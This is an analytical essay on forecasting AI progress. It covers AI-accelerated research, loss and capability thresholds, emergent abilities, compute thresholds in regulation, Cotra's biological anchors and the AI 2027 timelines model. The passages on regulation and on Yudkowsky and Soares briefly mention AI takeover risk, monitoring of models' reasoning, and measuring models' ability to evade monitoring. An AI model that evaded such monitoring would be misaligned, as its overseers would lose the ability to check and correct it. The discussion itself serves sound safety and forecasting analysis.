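Extra research compute could also explain part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but companies also use chips for experiments, and Tadepalli argues that this research compute explains much of the acceleration at Anthropic. By his formula, a company with four times the research compute its old trend predicted would make software progress almost twice as fast, even without help from AI.

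Nevertheless, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR had access to data on compute and bottlenecks that outsiders lack. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so critics can't test whether METR gave enough weight to experiments.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

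Scale-dependent algorithms, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, raise a different problem. Forecasters who want to know whether feedback can run away usually estimate a ratio called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In the model above, r equals λ/β when people and chips do all the research. If AI takes over all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. But the companies in the historical data were also increasing their training compute, which made scale-dependent algorithms look better. In a software intelligence explosion, where AI improves its own algorithms much faster than anyone can add chips, compute would be almost constant, so the historical value of r would be too high.

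Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the effect is probably small. In his hypothetical example, a new design is 1.1 times as efficient in small training runs and 4 times as efficient in very large ones. A company that discovers the design and then increases its compute a thousandfold would credit it with a fourfold gain, most of which the company would not have seen if its compute had stayed fixed.

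Davidson guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, so compute grows only a little between comparisons and can distort the result only slightly. His worked example uses a longer gap of one year. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would take 10^26 operations, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. To remove the bias, the company trains another model with the 2026 methods but only 10^25 operations. Matching that smaller model with 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the corrected gain is 2.5-fold.

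A correction of that size would still matter. On a logarithmic scale, going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold reduces the growth rate by about 24 percent. An estimated r of 1.5 would fall to about 1.1, still high enough for acceleration, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which is too low. Comparisons a few months apart should need a smaller correction, but Davidson is only guessing that companies make them that often. His argument is therefore more convincing as a reply to the claim that scale dependence rules out an explosion than as a reason to ignore scale dependence. For now, only companies can make the correction, and he asks them to publish the data it requires.

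### Telling a one-off speed-up from a compounding one

A one-off speed-up produces a steeper straight line, whereas compounding makes the line keep bending upwards. The two are hard to tell apart at first. dprkay gives the recent trend on Anthropic's internal index as 29 points a year. The table compares a steady rise at that rate with one whose pace starts at 29 points a year and doubles over the following year:

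| Time from now | Steady pace | Pace that doubles in a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.3 points | 7.9 points | 0.7 |
| 6 months | 14.5 points | 17.3 points | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 29 points | 41.8 points | 12.8 |

Epoch AI's ranges for single models on the public index are four to eight points wide, so six months of results would probably not show whether progress has accelerated, but a year's might. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which could hide an acceleration unless researchers add harder tests.

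The figures published so far do not show a second speed-up. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in Anthropic's private August report, and METR's overall estimate for October was about 2. These estimates are too rough and too close together in time to rule out compounding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so those models may already have been unusually helpful.

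Results from other companies would help too. If nostalgebraist is right, each developer should speed up once, when it adopts large-scale reinforcement learning, and then improve along a straight line. If AI assistance is the main cause, companies with similarly good internal models should speed up at about the same time, and again after their staff get much better models. METR recorded when most of Anthropic's employees first got access to each model, so Anthropic's dates for this comparison are already available. dprkay expects a fairly long delay before a new model affects research. If so, a speed-up on the day a model arrives would point to some other cause.

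The most direct test would be a period in which a company's research staff and chips hardly grew while its AI systems kept improving. If feedback were strong enough to compound, algorithmic progress would keep accelerating. If AI had only raised the slope of the old trend, progress would slow as new ideas became harder to find.

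## Do smooth trends show when an important capability will arrive?

Even a correct forecast of pretraining loss in 2028 wouldn't show whether AI could then run a laboratory, unless we also knew how low the loss must be for that. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the research institute MIRI, argue that nobody knows how low that is. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) warns that AI much more capable than people would kill everyone. Its online supplement *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* explains why the book doesn't predict exactly when this would happen.

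They accept that a line that has been steady for years often continues for another year or two, but they object that nobody knows what a model at a given point on the line will be able to do. A forecaster can project perplexity, for example, but not how well a model with that perplexity will play chess. Developers have to run the model to find out. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky making a similar complaint when OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level on the chart.

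This argument doesn't favour early dates over late ones. If nobody knows which loss corresponds to a dangerous ability, the trend can't show whether that ability is one year away or ten.

Solar forecasters have an easier task because buyers decide largely on price. Suppose solar electricity costs 60 dollars per megawatt-hour and gets 10 percent cheaper every year, while a gas plant charges 40 dollars. Solar matches the gas plant's price after ln(60/40) / 0.105, or about 3.9 years. Buyers also care about storage and power lines, so the date of a switch remains uncertain. But the forecaster knows years in advance that 40 dollars is an important level, whereas people don't choose an AI system because its loss has reached a particular level, such as 0.70.

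### How steady improvement can produce a sudden change

Many useful tasks are a series of steps that all have to go right. If a model completes each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the result, then the chance of completing n steps is p^n:

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
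| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

For a customer with 20-step tasks, the model's success rate rises from just over one in ten to four in five, although its reliability per step rises by only nine percentage points. A customer with 5-step tasks may have found the model useful much earlier, and one with 100-step tasks may still think it useless.

The chance of completing a task of n steps reaches 50 percent when the error rate per step falls to about 0.69/n, which is 3.5 percent for 20 steps. A forecaster who knew the number of steps and the trend in errors could predict the jump in success. Pretraining loss provides neither, because it is an average over every token, including many that don't affect whether a task succeeds.

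On SWE-CoWork, a benchmark of coding work in a simulated company, the best agents similarly pass almost two-thirds of the individual tests but fully complete only 8 of the 101 tasks, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If each task had six independent tests and an agent had a two-thirds chance of passing each one, it would complete about 9 percent of the tasks, since (2/3)^6 ≈ 0.09.

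The formula underestimates the success rate of models that can notice and fix their own mistakes. A model that errs in 10 percent of steps but fixes half of those errors has an effective reliability of 95 percent per step, which raises its success rate on a 20-step task from 12 to 36 percent. A developer could improve this ability through reinforcement learning without lowering pretraining loss.

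### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities of large language models as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On several tests, including arithmetic, scores stayed close to random guessing as models grew and then rose steeply.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the scoring method caused many of these jumps. Under exact-match scoring, a sum with one wrong digit scores zero. Raising a model's accuracy on each digit from 60 to 90 percent therefore raises its score on five-digit answers from 8 to 59 percent. When the researchers gave partial credit, the arithmetic of GPT-3 models improved smoothly. They also found that over 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred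 under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

Their result is good evidence that a smooth trend often lies behind an abrupt one. But the abrupt change still matters to people who depend on the outcome, since an accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit. A forecaster also has to know which smooth quantity to track. For addition it is clearly the accuracy of each digit, but nobody has a list of the steps in running a laboratory that could be tracked the same way.

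A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* argues that scores on an older test of text prediction did not show when models would become useful. The test measured loss in bits per character, a different unit from OpenAI's, and lower is better. A model at 0.95 was a toy and one at 0.90 was largely useless, so it was not obvious that one at 0.80 would be useful. The commenter adds that OpenAI's staff may have had faith in larger models, but in 2015 they could not have said that interesting behaviour would start at around a billion parameters.

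### What researchers can predict from loss

Later experiments showed a closer connection between loss and test scores. In 2024, researchers trained more than 30 language models of different sizes on the same collection of text and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss got similar scores whatever their size. On some tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even when the researchers used smoother scoring rules, so the choice of scoring rule can't explain every jump. But the researchers could locate these thresholds only because they had models with losses above and below them.

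Developers have also predicted scores before training a large model. For GPT-4, OpenAI forecast the pass rate on part of a programming benchmark from models that had used as little as a thousandth of the compute. Meta forecast a science exam score for its largest Llama 3 model. It first used training compute to predict the probability the model would assign to the correct answers, then converted this into a score using results from other models. The forecast covered a 10,000-fold range of compute and was only slightly too low.

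These successes suggest that Yudkowsky and Soares go too far with their chess example. A developer with a series of smaller models that already played some chess could probably forecast the next model's strength fairly well. Such a forecast requires an existing test, smaller models with at least a little of the skill, and training methods that stay much the same.

Training methods change quickly. In Ivanov's data on downloadable models, the ECI at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year. A loss threshold that was correct in January 2025 would be off by about 14 points two years later, roughly twice the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

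Loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose one model answers 90 percent of two-choice questions correctly but always gives its chosen answer a probability of only 60 percent. Its average loss is 0.55. A second model answers only 85 percent correctly, but gives its chosen answer a probability of 90 percent when it is right and 60 percent when it is wrong. Its average loss is 0.23, which is much better, even though it makes more mistakes.

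### Abilities that no model has yet

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is most reliable for tasks AI can already do at a basic level, and much less reliable for tasks it can't do at all. He cites a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that listed what AI could and could not do. The table did not mention question answering, programming, mathematics or image generation, all of which had become important by 2025. Someone who extended the trends of 2016 would have predicted improvements in the abilities in the table and missed these.

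Erdil finds the same problem in an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who predicted in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied his estimates of the share of tasks that language models can help with (20 percent), the share of those that are profitable to automate (23 percent), and the cost reduction on each (about 15 percent). Erdil considers the result reasonable for a better version of the models of the time, but it leaves out every task that those models could not do.

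Erdil proposes using the human brain to estimate what such tasks require. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 by the age of 30. Developers already train models with more than that, so he concludes that they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Developers had probably used 10^26 to 10^30 operations in total by 2025, and Erdil's upper limit for evolution is 10^45. He assumes that the compute needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the two. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives about a 20 percent chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, though he thinks other considerations should raise it again.

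This method has the advantage of treating the threshold as unknown, but its result depends heavily on the assumed range. With an upper limit of 10^36 instead of 10^45, the same calculation would give 30 to 50 percent before any adjustment.

### OpenAI's loss windows

Pachocki connects loss to abilities by looking at what earlier models could do. KIberblick lists the levels he describes:

| Log-perplexity | Abilities that came with it |
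|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Below 0.80 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The mathematical results are his most striking example. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027.

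The timing suggests that the new model caused the change, but a new model usually comes with new reinforcement learning as well as a lower loss. The rest of the mapping is weaker evidence. Loss fell and abilities grew over the same years, so any measure that improved steadily would match the same list. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but very different abilities. The size of a fall in loss also doesn't indicate how much will change. When loss falls from 0.80 to 0.76, the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct token rises only from 45 to 47 percent.

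The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is only partly testable. OpenAI can measure when a model reaches that range, but Pachocki says he does not know which abilities will appear and that perhaps nobody is testing for them today. Almost any impressive result could count as a success, and if no new ability appeared, a defender could say that researchers had not looked in the right place. OpenAI could make the forecast testable by publishing a list of unsolved problems and predicting how many a model at 0.70 would solve with a stated amount of reinforcement learning.

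Another difficulty, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.30, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 15 percent of the loss that models can still eliminate. If the minimum is 0.60, the same fall would remove 44 percent. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers, the first case would take about 6 times as much effective compute and the second nearly 500 times. OpenAI's code may follow a different exponent, but the example shows that the compute needed for a given fall in loss depends heavily on the unknown minimum.

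### Thresholds in working hours

Supporters of trend forecasting can reply that they have better measures than loss, since a loss of 0.70 doesn't correspond to any particular job. A METR time horizon of 40 hours, for example, suggests a week's work. Tests of specific abilities, such as breaking into a computer network, are even easier to interpret.

This largely answers the complaint that nobody knows what the height of the line means, but users still have to decide how reliable a model must be. If a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its horizon at 80 percent success is about a third of its horizon at 50 percent, and its horizon at 99 percent is about one sixty-ninth. Under this simple assumption, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent could do tasks of almost nine hours at 80 percent and 23-minute tasks at 99 percent. The right threshold for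 a company depends on how much a failure costs and how easily its staff can notice one.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Naam converted the matching models' ECI scores into METR time horizons and compared them with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures. At 80 percent success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114 times as long as the companies' figures.

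Naam also makes the comparison with the frontier of 1 September 2026, which converts to 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He attributes the gap mainly to the messiness of real work. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can score as a success or failure, so they tend to leave out less clear-cut ones.

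The conversion between ECI points and time horizons is one weak point. If five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, a ten-point error changes the ratio fourfold. Using the frontier instead of the matching model also raises OpenAI's ratio about fourfold, from 33 to 133.

Naam's critics have objected that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because, he says, it has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic's models may therefore still be far ahead, but that couldn't explain the 33-fold gap, which comes from comparing OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own results.

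Tasks that an agent cannot do at any length could greatly shorten its 80 percent horizon. OpenAI's agents have completed 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. If mistakes were equally likely in every minute, a model with a 12-minute horizon at 80 percent success would complete less than 4 percent of three-hour tasks. The 46 percent success rate and the 12-minute horizon are consistent if about 17 percent of tasks fail whatever their length, perhaps because an agent lacks access to something it needs. On the remaining tasks, the 80 percent horizon would be over an hour, and the 133-fold gap would shrink to about 24-fold.

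This calculation is only illustrative, because the two figures may cover different kinds of work. Companies also face impossible and badly described tasks, and may not be able to recognise them in advance. Naam's figures may therefore be a good guide to what happens when staff give the models their ordinary work, even if the figures understate what the models can do on well-prepared tasks.

A large gap does not necessarily mean a long delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's recent pace of one every 3.6 months. But the delay would stay at 18 months only if horizons on internal work grew as fast as those on benchmarks, and by Naam's figures OpenAI's did not between June and October 2026. If that continues, horizons on real work will fall further behind those on benchmarks, although four months is a short period to judge from.

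### Thresholds in regulation

Regulators have had to set training-compute thresholds without knowing where dangerous abilities begin. An American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

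Nothing in particular happens to a model at either number. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. Developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud companies can check it, and more of it tends to make models more capable. But Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and recommend that regulators test a model's abilities directly to decide which safeguards it needs.

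A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of ability every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually, a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would need only 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, which is below the European threshold. According to IT之家's report on Anthropic's disclosure, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, so the American rule would not have covered them if it were still in force.

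Regulators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but it would then cover more small developers. They might want to raise it if models near the threshold turned out to be fairly harmless. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining compute, partly because later training usually used about 1 percent as much. They acknowledged that later training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. Large-scale reinforcement learning has since made it riskier to leave later training out of the count.

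Pachocki wants AI companies to use loss in a similar way, together with other measurements. They would agree on a limit and not cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The next limit would then apply. The rule doesn't require anyone to know what a model with a loss of 0.70 will be able to do, but someone still has to choose the limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

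A limit on loss would also leave other sources of progress unrestricted. Ivanov estimates that such a limit could at most halve the pace of AI progress, if his results for downloadable models also hold for the leading companies' models. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan objects that companies would then turn to reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous, and that a developer can change a model's measured loss by training or testing it differently.

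Anthropic reportedly plans instead to track several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are much closer than loss or compute to the abilities that worry regulators. But developers can test for them only once they have a model, whereas they can calculate training compute before training starts.

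## How do errors build up when several trends are chained?

To predict when AI will gain a new capability, a forecaster must guess how much computation it requires, then estimate when a developer will have that much. The second step usually combines separate trends in spending, price-performance and algorithmic progress. The forecast is therefore a chain of estimates, and an error in any of them changes the predicted date.

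### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020) built the best-known model of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the framework treats compute as a key bottleneck, so it replaces a vague question about intelligence with one about numbers of operations.

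The first link is the training compute that a transformative model would need with the methods of 2020:

training compute = F × H × K · P^α

F is the number of operations per second the model performs when running at human speed. P is its number of parameters, and K · P^α is the number of examples needed to train it. H is the horizon length, roughly how many seconds of experience each example takes.

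Cotra estimated that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and she based F on the assumption that an AI system would need ten times as many. She set P in proportion to F, at about 3 × 10^14, and α at around 0.8. Errors therefore grow even within this first link. If F is wrong by one order of magnitude, so is P, and the training compute is wrong by 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 orders of magnitude.

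Cotra was least sure about H. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one that learns to run a company might have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good. Raising H from one second to one year multiplies the requirement by about 30 million, or 7.5 orders of magnitude. The median requirement for a roughly brain-sized model therefore ranges from 10^31 to 10^38 operations.

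Cotra combined these estimates with three others drawn from biology:

| Hypothesis | Basis for the compute required | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation while a person grows up, adjusted upwards | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from seconds or minutes of experience | 20% |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
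| Medium or long horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from hours to years of experience | 45% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10^41 operations | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | 10% |

She also ruled out requirements below 10^23 operations and gave less weight to those below 10^27, because a company would probably have built such a model already if so few operations were enough.

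Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives the median requirement as 10^35 operations. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, used about 10^23, 12 orders of magnitude fewer. The other three links (spending, price-performance and algorithms) determine how quickly developers close that gap. If together they raise effective compute 2.5-fold a year, it grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and closing the gap takes 12 / 0.4 = 30 years. This simplified calculation gives 2050, close to the median in Cotra's full model.

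### How the errors combine

Let G be the gap in orders of magnitude and g the yearly growth of effective compute in the same unit. The waiting time is

T = G / g

Suppose that G is 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and g is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The central forecast is ten years. The uncertain gap alone gives the date a standard deviation of 3 / 1, or three years. The uncertain growth rate alone gives it about 10 × 0.2 / 1², or two years. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

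√(3² + 2²) = 3.6 years

The total is less than five years because independent errors sometimes cancel. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* uses the same principle to explain why quick estimates often work. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But this requires every guess to be roughly right. If one is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the other four can do little to offset it.

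Errors that tend to push the date the same way cancel less often. With contributions of three and two years, the standard deviation of the date is √(13 + 12r), where r is the correlation between them:

| Correlation, r | Standard deviation of the date |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.6 years |
| 0 | 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 5 years |

A positive r means that a forecaster who overestimates the gap also tends to underestimate growth. This can easily happen when someone starts in 2026 from a target stated in terms of 2020 methods. If they underestimate algorithmic progress, they will underestimate how much effective compute has already grown, which makes the gap look larger, and also how fast it is growing now.

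The growth rate has correlated parts too. If spending, price-performance and algorithms each have a standard deviation of 0.115, the standard deviation of their sum is 0.2 when they are independent and 0.35 when they always move together. Moving together raises the standard deviation of the date from 3.6 to 4.6 years. A fall in investment could slow all three at once, because companies would buy fewer chips and run fewer experiments.

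An error in the target shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount, equal to the error divided by the growth rate. If growth is one order of magnitude a year, a target that is seven orders too high delays the date by seven years. At 0.4 orders a year, it delays the date by 17.5 years. Better data on trends can't remove this error. In the example, knowing the growth rate exactly would only reduce the standard deviation of the date from 3.6 years to three.

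These formulas are approximations for fairly small errors. Since growth is in the denominator, slow growth delays the date more than fast growth advances it, so a realistic range extends further on the late side. A growth rate of 1.4 lowers the ten-year forecast to 7.1 years, while a rate of 0.6 raises it to 16.7.

### Replacing the brain with a scaling law

Epoch AI published a chained model in 2023 that keeps the trends in spending, hardware and algorithms but doesn't use the brain. Its Direct Approach estimates how much compute a model would need to write scientific papers that a human judge could not reliably tell from a scientist's. It starts from the formula for loss in the Chinchilla study:

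L = E + A · N^(−0.34) + B · D^(−0.28)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that no model can avoid. The excess loss, L − E, measures the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text. If the excess halves, the judge must read about twice as many tokens to be equally sure.

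Epoch AI assumed that a transformative model would have to go undetected for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (80 percent interval), a range it chose with the length of a scientific paper in mind. It also assumed that a human judge would need about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge. Both figures come from polls of its staff, and it calls its estimates highly speculative.

The scaling law magnifies errors in these guesses. When a developer balances model size and training data to use as little compute as possible, the compute required grows as the number of tokens over which the model must go undetected, raised to the power 1/0.34 + 1/0.28, or about 6.5. Going undetected for ten times as long therefore takes 6.5 more orders of magnitude of compute. The 80 percent interval covers a factor of 111, which corresponds to about 13 orders of magnitude of compute, more than the whole gap in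 Cotra's forecast. Epoch AI then narrowed the range, partly because the method gives an upper limit and a route that needs less compute might exist.

The finished model gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 90 percent chance by 2084. The range extends much further after the median than before it, partly because Epoch AI limited algorithmic progress and the share of the world economy that a training run could use. In some simulations, growth therefore slows before effective compute reaches the target. Replacing the brain as the basis for the target made it easier to connect to language models, but the early and late dates were still nearly six decades apart.

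### What went wrong in the 2020 forecast

By early 2026, most forecasters in the field expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked why Cotra's median had been so much later. He used data from John Crox, whose *Takeoff speeds update* updated Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Davidson's model added the help that AI gives to research.

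Alexander finds that Cotra came close on spending and price-performance, which he considers impressive for a forecast made before the boom in data centres. She left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress. She expected methods to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but in the Epoch AI data that Crox used, efficiency rose 200 percent a year, which means it tripled.

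Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a benchmark but not on a transformative task that no model can do yet. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her model. In the simplified calculation, using the study's rate unchanged would have brought the date forward by six or seven years, which was still not nearly enough. Alexander adds that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, such as matching AlexNet.

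The share of the error that came from algorithms depends on the growth rate the old forecast assumed. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Crox gives about 2.5-fold for Davidson's original model, a figure that also fits Cotra's median date better. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 77 percent of the shortfall if the forecast assumed 3.6-fold growth and 58 percent if it assumed 2.5-fold. If the 2.5-fold figure is right, the forecast also underestimated physical compute by more than Alexander suggests.

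Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it has Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's own account shows that this required a lower target as well as faster growth. Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1 to 100 percent takes about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, so the estimate implied a target of 2 × 10^32 operations instead of 10^36. Crox made the changes one at a time:

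| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth of compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower target | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The lower target moved the date more than the faster growth did. The two effects can't be added together, because faster growth covers each order of magnitude in fewer years. After allowing for limits on spending, Crox gave scenarios from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of about 2030. He acknowledges that the 2.5 percent figure is hard to support with data, so the corrected date still depends on a judgement about the target.

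Alexander thinks Cotra's anchors worked reasonably well, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. The estimate barely changes if one keeps only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. He also writes that the choice of horizon hardly matters across a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, but the medians for short and long horizons are seven orders apart, more than half of that gap. At 10.7-fold growth a year, seven orders take about seven years.

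Several errors in Cotra's forecast pushed the date later, as we would expect if the errors were positively correlated. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten suggested a common cause: an early date might have seemed absurd in 2020, so a forecaster might unconsciously have chosen inputs that gave a later, more respectable one. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom in estimating algorithmic progress, since she had found only one suitable study. The commenter answered that her 2022 update shortened the forecast through about five other changes, so she did have room to adjust the result. Nobody can properly test this explanation, but it is a reason not to treat one person's inputs as independent.

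The stated range was also too narrow. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to a date as early as the median of 2026. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn changed several of her inputs in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and obtained earlier dates. He attributed the overconfidence to her use of single values instead of ranges for important quantities, such as the rate at which compute gets cheaper. This is like setting the standard deviation of growth to zero in the formula above.

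Alexander is encouraged that so few inputs had to change. But the corrected date of 2030 matches only what forecasters expected in 2026, so it does not yet show that the target was right.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that the amount of computation the brain uses is a poor guide to how much an AI system needs, and that averaging several guesses doesn't help when nobody understands the process they describe. He also expected researchers to search hard for better AI techniques and find ones that made the calculation irrelevant, so he thought AGI would probably arrive well before 2050.

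Cotra's evolution anchor assumes that the average ancestor had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, performing about 10,000 operations a second. She multiplied this by 10^21 animals and about a billion years. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the computation inside individual worms has no bearing on how humans evolved. It also rejects Alexander's argument that the extreme anchors cancel out. An economist whose growth forecast included the Second Coming at one end and helpful aliens at the other might get a sensible average, but nobody would trust the rest of the forecast.

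To judge how AI compares with the brain, Cotra looked at how other engineered devices compare with their biological counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph argues, in a comment Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they contained little information about the algorithms of 2020.

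Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, where Cotra also worked, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism concerned assumptions the report did not make. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defended the method as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. That is a reasonable defence of a rough estimate, but the bounds are also doubtful if the true date is near 2030.

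Alexander credits Yudkowsky with expecting an earlier date, but sees no change in methods large enough to make the calculation irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees, citing reasoning models. GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter there replied that the extra computation reasoning models use to answer soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training. Reasoning added a source of progress for which Cotra's model had no separate link, though it did not make the concept of effective compute useless.

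### The AI 2027 model and its critics

The timelines model behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, used METR's time horizon instead of a compute target. One of its two methods forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's work 30 times as fast and at a thirtieth of the cost. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough.

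The forecasters gave about 40 percent probability to steady doubling and 40 percent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. On the second curve, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

However large n is, the total never exceeds 45 months. A horizon that started at one nanosecond would also become infinite within 45 months.

The next table shows how much the shape matters. It counts 2,000 working hours in a year and leaves out the extra speed-up that the model adds for AI's help with research:

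| Curve | Time to a 1.5-month horizon | Time to a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each takes 5 percent less time than the last | 36 months | 51 months |
| Each takes 10 percent less time than the last | 29 months | 37 months |

The two forecasters' thresholds differ 80-fold. This gap moves the forecast date by more than two years if doubling is steady, but by only about eight months under the 10 percent curve, so assuming that curve hides most of their disagreement about the target.

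A pseudonymous computational physicist examined the model's code in mid-2025. The original version ran many simulations with different inputs but held two inputs fixed at 15 minutes and 10 percent, so its range of dates left out two important sources of uncertainty. The critic also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Even the curve labelled "exponential" accelerated, because the model added the effect of AI assistance to every curve. When the critic ran that part of the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was already 66 percent faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated a gain of only 3 to 30 percent from AI tools.

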